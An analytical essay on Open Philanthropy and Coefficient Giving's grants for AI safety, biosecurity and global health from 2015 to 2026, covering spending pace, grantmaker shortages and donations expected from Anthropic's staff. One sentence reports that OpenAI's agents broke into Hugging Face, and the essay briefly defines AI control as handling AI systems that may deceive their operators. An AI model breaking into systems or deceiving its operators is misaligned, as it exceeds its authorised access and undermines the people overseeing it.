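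## How much Open Philanthropy gave to AI risk, 2015 to 2026

The areas that Good Ventures left in 2024 had received under $30 million a year. Over the next two years, Open Philanthropy's AI spending grew by far more than that. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected the year's total to pass $1 billion. AI's share of all giving rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about a third in 2025. It probably rose only a little in 2026, because grants for global health grew even faster.

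### The yearly sums

According to Forbes India, Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million around 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The $30 million for OpenAI followed in 2017. For 2018, Karnofsky reported a combined figure of well over $100 million for six programs, including AI. He said the year's largest AI grant was five years of funding to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a students' side project that grew into MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

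| Year | AI (single grants before 2024) | Total giving | AI's share | GiveWell's recommendations | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1 million to the Future of Life Institute | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | $500,000 to MIRI | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI over three years | – | – | $75 million | – |
| 2018 | Part of well over $100 million for six programs | Well over $170 million | – | About $70 million | – |
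| 2019–2023 | Single grants, such as $250,000 for the future MATS | – | – | $300 million pledged in 2023 for three years | – |
| 2024 | $168 million | Over $640 million | About 26% | $87 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | Over $1 billion | About 35% | About $100 million, the pledge's yearly average | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $2.1 billion | Roughly 35–40% | $1 billion | Over $150 million by September |

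The AI and biosecurity figures from 2024 on come from Coefficient Giving, and the 2024 total comes from Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit*. Both yearly totals are minimums, so AI's share was at most 26% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

These sums measure different things. The AI figures cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding," which may or may not include grants for AI policy. If it doesn't, AI's real share was higher. The organization's fieldbuilding grants have also paid for career advice and training on other catastrophic risks, and counting those as AI money would overstate the share.

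A commitment normally counts in full in the year staff approve it, even when the recipient will spend it over several years. Total giving is all the money the organization "directed," including grants it recommended to other donors. Berger put those donors' share at about 15% for 2024, which fits the reported $100 million or so out of $640 million. Outside donors gave over $300 million in two years, mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. AI therefore made up a larger share of the couple's own giving than of the total. If every AI dollar had come from Good Ventures, AI would have been about 31% of its giving in 2024 and 44% in 2025.

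Adding up the public grants database can't settle these questions, because the database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger warned in March 2025 that it gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of Open Philanthropy's work. According to a comment in the thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, the organization now lists only selected grants.

Little of the money went to technical AI safety research, which many rationalists consider the central problem. Technical AI safety grants came to $46 million in 2024, about 7% of Open Philanthropy's giving that year and roughly half of what GiveWell's charities received. In 2025 they rose to $157 million, about 16% of the total, across more than 200 grants. If the categories match, technical research accounts for three-fifths of the growth in AI spending between the two years.

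### The large grants of 2026

In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because some teams would spend their limited time starting organizations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028. But six months later the organization reported that it had committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. August was exceptional, since the other eleven months will average about $59 million each if the year's total comes to $1 billion.

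Much of the increase came from a few very large grants. Of the organization's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million, most were made in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will study how to align AI with human goals. That is almost as much as the organization committed to AI in all of 2024.

Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years. Redwood works on AI control, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to deceive its operators. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Stan (2026) had described Redwood as running on a $36 million grant in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, a few days before Coefficient Giving published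 its figure. Greenblatt and Redwood's head, Buck Shlegeris, have both argued at length on the forums where rationalists criticize the funder, so it does support some people in that circle.

Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, received a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. The Redwood and Epoch grants together add $138 million to the commitments for 2026, but they come to about $58 million a year over their terms. Commitments of $1 billion in a year therefore don't mean that the field spent $1 billion that year.

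The organization also moved faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Staff first spoke with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, about an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and approved an initial $10 million twelve days later. This bears on Habryka's complaint that staff and donors communicated too little to settle doubtful cases. Requiring fewer approvals gives cautious people fewer chances to stop a grant, though it doesn't help a group whose work the donors have already ruled out.

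### Global health grew even faster

In October 2023, Open Philanthropy pledged $300 million over three years to GiveWell's recommendations, and GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for 2026. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase "a one-off surge," so it is a poor guide to later years.

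The December decision rested on an unusually open comparison of cost-effectiveness. In 2025, staff at Coefficient Giving and GiveWell checked how each organization would score a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving's methods rated GiveWell's grants only about 11% higher than GiveWell's own methods did, but rated Coefficient Giving's grants about three times as high as GiveWell's researchers did. The larger gap arose mostly because policy and research grants depend on guesses about success that GiveWell tends to distrust. GiveWell therefore rated its grants, relative to Coefficient Giving's, about 2.7 times as high as Coefficient Giving's staff did. Coefficient Giving's staff gave both views equal weight, raised their correction from 1.18 to 1.6, and made a smaller adjustment for health benefits. Together, these changes made GiveWell's programs look 44% better than before.

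These two friendly organizations have similar values and work in the part of philanthropy with the best data, but their estimates differed by a factor of nearly three, so there is little reason to expect a precise comparison between bed nets and AI safety.

In July Coefficient Giving also halved its standard for global health grants. A dollar now has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which works out to $100 per extra year of healthy life instead of $50. By the organization's conversion, the new bar equals about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, and GiveWell had already lowered its own bar from 8 to 6. GiveWell's weakest grants therefore still did about a third more good per dollar than the weakest ones Coefficient Giving would now accept, which was the main reason to send GiveWell more money. GiveWell's programs can also use more money without becoming much less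 effective, since delivering vaccines to another district is easier than repeating a successful policy campaign.

The lower bar also makes AI grants easier to justify for a donor who counts only people now alive. The hypothetical grant that saves a life for $1,250 met the old standard only if the catastrophe came within about 17 years. At $100 per year of life, it passes if the catastrophe comes within about 35 years. But this assumes that money for AI safety still does as much good as before, and the large grants of 2026 will have funded many of the best opportunities.

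GiveWell granted $418 million from all its donors in 2025. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it expects the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Other health programs also grew. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invites people to propose new funds, each with one manager responsible for solving a particular problem, and offers $10 million to $50 million or more to those ready to operate at scale. On September 18, Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with cuts in foreign aid.

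Its farm animal grants are harder to track. Coefficient Giving says it is "significantly growing" them in 2026 but gives no amount. Berger's annual reviews describe this work by its results, such as the 141 new cage-free commitments one grantee won from companies in 2024.

### Why the organization sped up

For AI, the organization gives shorter timelines as a main reason. Berger's letter adds that more capable models made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment, so by early 2025 useful research was limited more by money and people than by ideas. He had already written that the organization's technical AI spending was too slow in 2024.

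Shorter AI timelines also led the organization to spend faster on global health. Coefficient Giving argues that if AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less charity, so a fixed sum does more good if donors spend it before that happens. The possibility of catastrophe is another reason to spend early, since nobody could use the money afterwards. Short timelines, which rationalists usually cite as a reason to move money from bed nets to AI safety, are therefore also a reason to buy more bed nets this year.

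Good Ventures wanted to spend faster, and its available assets had grown about 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025. In 2018 Karnofsky had chosen to hold money in reserve, and in March 2025 Berger still called it an open question whether to advise the foundation to spend significantly faster because of AI. By July 2026 Open Philanthropy was deferring more to the couple behind Good Ventures on how fast to spend, because it expected other donors to give more later.

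Many of those donors would be people made rich by AI. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger told Semafor's editor that AI wealth might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan reports that the projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Before the sale, the company had committed 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good, a stake worth $75 billion to $100 billion according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*. If the fund gave away 5% of that each year and a tenth of the grants went to AI safety, the field would gain $375 million to $500 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025.

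If a funder expects new donors to arrive, diminishing returns are a reason to give now, because a field gets more value from steady funding than from a lean year followed by a very well-funded one. Suppose a field receives $200 million a year from existing donors, Good Ventures has $1 billion to give it over two years, and new donors may bring another $1 billion in the second year.

| Good Ventures' plan | Field's funding if new donors come | Field's funding if they don't |
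|---|---|---|
| $500 million each year | $700 million, then $1.7 billion | $700 million, then $700 million |
| Everything in the first year | $1.2 billion, then $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion, then $200 million |

With logarithmic returns, spending everything in the first year is as good as about 10% more funding in both years if the donors come, and as bad as a 30% cut in both years if they don't. So the foundation should do this only if it thinks the donors have at least about a four-in-five chance of coming. At even odds, it does best to spend around $630 million in the first year, which is more than half the money but far from all of it. The example leaves out the benefit that Coefficient Giving stresses most, which is that money now helps groups hire and expand so that they can use later donations well. That benefit would justify spending somewhat faster.

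Coefficient Giving admits that the later money may never arrive. The amount depends on the value of some volatile assets, the share of them that their owners give away soon, and the share of those gifts that reaches global health. If each were half of what staff expect, the total would be an eighth of what they expect. The organization thinks it is as likely to receive much more money than expected as to receive little or none. That is a reason not to ignore a possible surplus, but the example shows that a donor with diminishing returns loses more from a shortfall than it gains from a surplus of the same size.

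A crash in the value of AI companies is a greater risk for global health than for AI safety. Stan observes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the other large AI safety donor, both have fortunes heavily exposed to AI, and asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80% of their value. A commenter suggested that AI safety funding might matter much less in that case. This is plausible, because a crash would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly than investors had expected. Children would still get malaria, however, and the charities that protect them would have expanded in expectation of donations they didn't receive.

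Tuna and Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which Tuna told Forbes India was partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. On October 22, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would donate any shares it gets from charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets.

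### Half for the long-run future

In 2018 Karnofsky expected at least half of the capital to go to the long-run future. AI and biosecurity together received about 31% of the money in 2024 and at most 42% in 2025. Coefficient Giving has published no total for 2026, so that year's shares have to be estimated. AI, GiveWell's recommendations and biosecurity already add up to more than $2.1 billion. All the other programs received about $480 million in 2025. If they stayed at that level, the 2026 total would be about $2.6 billion, with 38% for AI and 44% for AI and biosecurity combined. Growth in those programs would lower these shares, and AI grants well above $1 billion would raise them.

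Had GiveWell's allocation stayed at $175 million, AI would have received about 55% of the total, and AI and GiveWell together nearly two-thirds. BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa’s institutions should be ready for it* reports that Berger expected giving to grow by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027, which would bring it to about $2.25 billion. On the estimate above, the organization passed that sum in 2026, a year earlier than he expected.

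The long-run share was below half in every year the organization has published figures for. It was probably below half over the whole period too, since Forbes India reported in late 2025 that global health had received the largest share of the couple's giving. But Karnofsky's 50% applied to everything the donors would ever give. By then they had given away a little over $4 billion and had about $21 billion left. Even if none of the first $4 billion had gone to the long-run future, they could still reach half by spending 60% of the rest on it. They have therefore not yet broken the 2018 plan, though that won't satisfy anyone who expects a catastrophe soon.

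The same calculation explains the size of the $1 billion GiveWell grant. The grant is almost 40% of estimated giving for 2026, almost four times the 10% that Karnofsky suggested for straightforward charity. But it brings the couple's lifetime giving to GiveWell's recommendations to a little over $2 billion, about 8% of the $25 billion they had given or still held.

These comparisons all count AI safety and biosecurity as longtermist work. But the organization's recent case for its AI grants doesn't rely on the value of future generations, so the 2018 categories may no longer describe how it divides its money.

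### Whether the growth breaks with diversification

The growth in AI grants came almost exactly ten years after Karnofsky argued for keeping staff in several causes, in case one worldview came to look much stronger. By then, Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel had worked on AI for Open Philanthropy for years, and several of the groups that received the largest grants had started with its support. This is good evidence that the early AI program had option value. It doesn't justify the large sums given to other causes in the meantime, because small teams would have kept the same options open.

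By the estimate above, Coefficient Giving increased its giving by about $1.6 billion in 2026, with about 40% of the increase going to AI and 55% to GiveWell's recommendations. An organization that had given up diversification would have put nearly all the new money into AI. Between 2024 and 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI grants grew sixfold, while its grants to GiveWell's charities grew more than elevenfold. A post in the Dalva thread quotes Moskovitz describing this as "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories."

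Dalva, in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, called the decision to give GiveWell more money a bad one, because he thinks that donations to AI safety, biosecurity, American democracy and some new technologies will do much more good over ten years than donations to global health. A rationalist who believes that AI safety is hundreds of times better than bed nets has a stronger objection, because by that estimate the extra $825 million for GiveWell was almost entirely wasted. Coefficient Giving's best reply is that the two programs hardly compete for staff time, which its AI team lacks, because GiveWell's researchers can place $1 billion with little work from Coefficient Giving. But the donors could have saved the $825 million for AI grants in 2027 or 2028. To someone with the critics' beliefs, giving it away now makes sense only if new donors will cover those grants.

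Worldview diversification now plays a modest part in Open Philanthropy's global health decisions. Berger sees GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants as "a modestly valuable additional form of worldview diversification" alongside his staff's riskier grants for policy and research. Otis Reid, who runs the global health work, thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already captures their advantages. They still reached the same decision, because equalizing the value of the next dollar was enough to justify it.

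The organization has published no such comparison between global health and AI. AI receives around 40% of the money, but an outsider can't tell whether staff think the next dollar does equal good in both areas, or whether they think AI is better and reserve some of the money for other worldviews. Staff didn't have to say in 2026, because nearly every program was growing. If AI stocks fall sharply and the new donors stay away, Coefficient Giving will have to decide which programs to cut, and its choice will show how strongly it ranks one worldview above another.

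## Whether more money could have been used well earlier

The complaint that diversification left AI safety underfunded assumes that the field could have used more money well earlier. But in 2016 Karnofsky guessed that returns would diminish steeply beyond tens of millions of dollars a year over the next decade. In 2025 the organization committed $351 million to AI. On Karnofsky's curve, where ten times the money does twice the good, the last dollar of that sum did a fifth as much good as the last dollar of a $35 million budget would have done.

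The organization still thought that money worth spending, and it expects to spend nearly three times as much in 2026. The field may now be able to use far more money than it could in 2016, or the organization may now accept weaker grants. Karnofsky's estimate may also have been too low from the start, which is what the critics need to show.

### What the growth of the field leaves open

If returns are logarithmic, a dollar's value is *k*/*x*, where *k* is the promise of the field and *x* is the money already in it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, estimates that donors gave about $9 million to the field in 2017, which must leave out Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI that year. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, so *x* has grown more than a hundredfold.

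If *k* stayed the same, a dollar in 2017 did over a hundred times as much good as a dollar in 2026, and holding money back was a serious mistake. If *k* also grew a hundredfold, because the field gained skilled people and better AI models to experiment on, the two dollars did equal good and waiting did no harm. Nobody has measured *k*, although *x* can be estimated. A funder that spent the right amount every year would have had the same rising totals as one that gave too little for eight years and then caught up.

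Early grants can also raise *k*, most obviously by training people. Open Philanthropy first supported MATS in 2019, with $250,000. The idea came from students linked to a Stanford group on existential risks, who wanted to spend a summer helping software engineers move into the field. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. In a March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger reported that MATS now has a few dozen staff and cohorts of around 100, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. By MATS's own count, over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

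Whether a bigger grant in 2019 would have done more depends on what was limiting growth. Suppose a program spends $50,000 on each scholar and trains 5, 10, 20, 40 and then 80 people, or 155 in five years. If supervisors are scarce, the program can grow only as fast as its own graduates learn to teach, and more money early on would do little to speed it up. But if there are plenty of supervisors and growth depends on how quickly the program can persuade donors with its results, a bigger early grant could train more people sooner.

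| First grant | Graduates by the end of year 5 if supervisors are scarce | Graduates by the end of year 5 if money is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 155 | 155 |
| $2.5 million | 155 | 1,550 |
| $250,000, one year earlier | 315 | 315 |

Outsiders can see only how MATS grew, and that would look the same whether a larger grant would have been wasted or produced ten times as many graduates. An earlier grant would have helped either way, at very little cost. Ten grants of this size would total $2.5 million, while Open Philanthropy gave $75 million to GiveWell's charities for 2017. If it made too few small grants for AI work, its spending on malaria nets is unlikely to be the reason.

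MATS is also a success picked in hindsight. Berger, whose wife joined its staff in December, doesn't list the small grants that failed, and without them nobody can work out how much the average grant achieved. Some alumni would have entered the field anyway, since MATS rejects at least 13 applicants for every one it accepts and so will tend to choose people with other options. But the number of applicants also suggests that the field could now train more people if it had more places.

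### From too few researchers to too few grantmakers

The organization's staff have named different obstacles at different times. In his letter, Berger says the obstacles in the first years were a lack of talent and of strategic clarity, meaning a settled view of which work would reduce the danger. Most of the early money went to training programs and young research centers, which were free to try different approaches. Berger's explanation is plausible because such a small field had few researchers to hire, and without a settled view a large budget might have bought a lot of the wrong work, as Yudkowsky thinks the smaller budget did.

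However, with funding, outsiders can become researchers within a few years, so a shortage of talent is partly the result of spending too little on training earlier. Open Philanthropy made the MATS grant four years after its first AI grants, and the idea came from the students.

By about 2024, Open Philanthropy was also short of grantmakers for technical AI safety. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that it had given surprisingly little to the field in recent years and perhaps had one full-time grantmaker for it. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team for these grants, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back for a year or two, partly because technical ones were hard to hire. He added that when staff looked for grants they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" ones they found.

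This search is some of the best evidence against the critics for those years, but it could find only projects that already existed. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and started an organization with the funder's seed money. Both had other job offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if her team had been smaller or slower. Without the grant, the researchers would have taken those jobs, and a later search for missed opportunities would have found no organization to fund.

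Berger says that by early 2025 the field was short of money and people rather than ideas. The technical team published a detailed call for proposals, changed how it approved grants and more than tripled its giving that year. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor in the field, so when Berger, its chief executive, calls funding a limit, he comes close to admitting that it could have given more. The number of capable researchers can hardly have tripled in a year, so some of the 2025 grants would probably have been worth making in 2024, when Berger says the team was slow.

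The complaint about dilution is strongest for late 2022 to 2024. The collapse of FTX had made each remaining dollar for work on catastrophic risks more valuable, yet in 2024 technical AI safety received about half as much as GiveWell's charities. But if Favaloro is right, another $50 million for AI in 2024 would have achieved little until somebody hired people to make the grants.

The organization now describes its grantmakers' time as the main limit on its giving. Muehlhauser, quoted by 80,000 Hours, expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year. A former colleague agrees. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work full-time, though he spent only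 20 minutes on the figure and has little confidence in it. If they direct $1 billion a year, each has to place $17 million to $33 million on average.

During his time at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that looked good enough wait too long or be rejected, mostly because nobody had time to assess them. The organization also paused its open call for AI policy proposals, partly so that staff could spend more time creating new projects. Hazell thought the field was far from being limited by money or ideas.

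All of these sources have an interest in the claim. Muehlhauser was recruiting, Hazell wanted more people to consider the profession, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. A shortage of staff also reflects better on a funder than an unwillingness to give. Still, Coefficient Giving has acted as though it believes the claim. Berger planned to add about 70 staff in 2026, and its *Project Tailwind* appeals for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns."

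Relieving a shortage of grantmakers takes little money. Suppose a new grantmaker places $30 million one year sooner than anyone else would have, and a dollar does 20% more good this year than next. The gain is worth $6 million, far more than a salary. Berger writes that some candidates could earn millions a year doing safety work at AI companies, and that his organization won't match that pay but may raise its own. Paying ten extra grantmakers $1 million each in 2024 would have cost Open Philanthropy about 6% of what it committed to AI that year.

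A shortage of grantmakers is therefore a reason to criticize the organization's management more than its division of money among worldviews. Diversification may still have contributed to the shortage by spreading leaders' attention across many causes, since they have to recruit and supervise the grantmakers and approve their work.

Faster hiring has risks of its own. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted particular grants, some of which had paid for advocacy that provoked a political backlash or for poor research that discredited a promising approach. Critics who want more money for AI often say that the $30 million for OpenAI was a similar mistake. A funder that had spent five times as much in 2017, with the same few people and the same beliefs, might have made more such mistakes.

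### Comparisons that could settle it

To estimate what more money would have done, a researcher needs projects that gained or lost funding for reasons unrelated to their quality. The Future Fund's projects come close, because it gave heavily and then shut down when FTX collapsed. An independent reviewer could compare the AI projects it funded with those that Open Philanthropy chose in the same period. If the two sets turned out about equally good, the field could have absorbed much more than Open Philanthropy was giving, and Karnofsky's curve was too steep. If most of the Future Fund's projects achieved little, he was probably about right.

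Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that some nonprofits had counted on Future Fund grants that never came. It would also help to know what happened to them. Money was not very scarce in 2023 if most of the good ones soon found other donors, but it was scarce if they closed or their founders took other jobs.

A reviewer could also compare proposals that only just passed Open Philanthropy's bar with ones that fell just short but went ahead with other money. Similar results would suggest that the bar was too high. The comparison would need care, because refused projects that find another donor are probably better than those that don't. Refusals are also private, so outsiders would need the funder's help. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe.

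Even a good study would measure things like papers, careers and new organizations. It could show that the last grants in a larger budget produced as much research per dollar as the first, but not whether the research made a catastrophe less likely.

### Money from Anthropic's staff

The value of a dollar given now also depends on how much money will follow it. Anthropic's initial public offering, completed on November 20, raised about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). Only about $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders and the rest went to the company, so the sale itself gave future donors little cash.

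Anthropic employees can sell their shares only in stages. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, most must commit to each sale in advance and then wait, often for 60 days. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) cites a reported value of $232 billion for the shares of about 5,300 employees. At that value, the first stage was worth about $23 billion, and the next will be worth about $81 billion if the price holds. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* adds that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

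The charitable promises are very large. The sums below for employees and the company's match are TechCrunch's estimates, as summarized in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

| Source of the money | Approximate value | What could delay or shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the offering price | The founders can revoke it |
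| The company's Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of its shares | $80 billion at $95 a share | The fund may spend slowly, and on other causes |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Employees may not carry them out |
| The company's match for those pledges | $53 billion | It depends on the employees' gifts |

All four depend on the share price, which limits how much can be given, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Some employees may also put shares into accounts from which they recommend grants years later. When the company let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares early in 2026, Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. Employees who expect the price to rise have a reason to hold their shares, which would delay their donations.

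A small share of the money would be enough to change the field of AI safety. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

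In December 2025, according to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at SecureBio to detect dangerous pathogens, reasoned that if large sums will reach certain charities next year, a donor's dollar is worth more to them now. If AI safety receives $1.5 billion in 2026 and $5 billion in 2028, then with logarithmic returns and no change in *k*, a dollar in 2026 does 3.3 times as much good as one in 2028. If there is only an even chance that the new money arrives, and the field otherwise stays at $1.5 billion, the advantage falls to about 1.5 times. Berger, quoted by KSL, likewise said that his organization might grow a lot partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends."

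The shortage of grantmakers makes this advice harder to follow. A dollar does more good now only if somebody can find a good use for it now, and Hazell is seriously worried that the field is not on track to use the money it may soon have. The best things to fund in advance are then training programs, new organizations and more grantmakers, because they raise *k* before the donations arrive. The same reasoning would have favored spending more on them before 2020, though Open Philanthropy could not have known then that staff at a company founded later would become so rich.

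The new donors may also avoid some of the groups that rationalists value. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, says it is reasonable to suspect that little of the money will reach MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If so, a dollar given to either group will be worth about as much in 2028 as it is now, even if the rest of the field becomes much richer.

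Reviewers of AI companies also face difficulty finding independent funding. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review companies' safety claims. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the policy's development, has noted that the company's employees could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Reviewers who turn that money down to protect their independence will need donors whose wealth doesn't depend on the companies under review.
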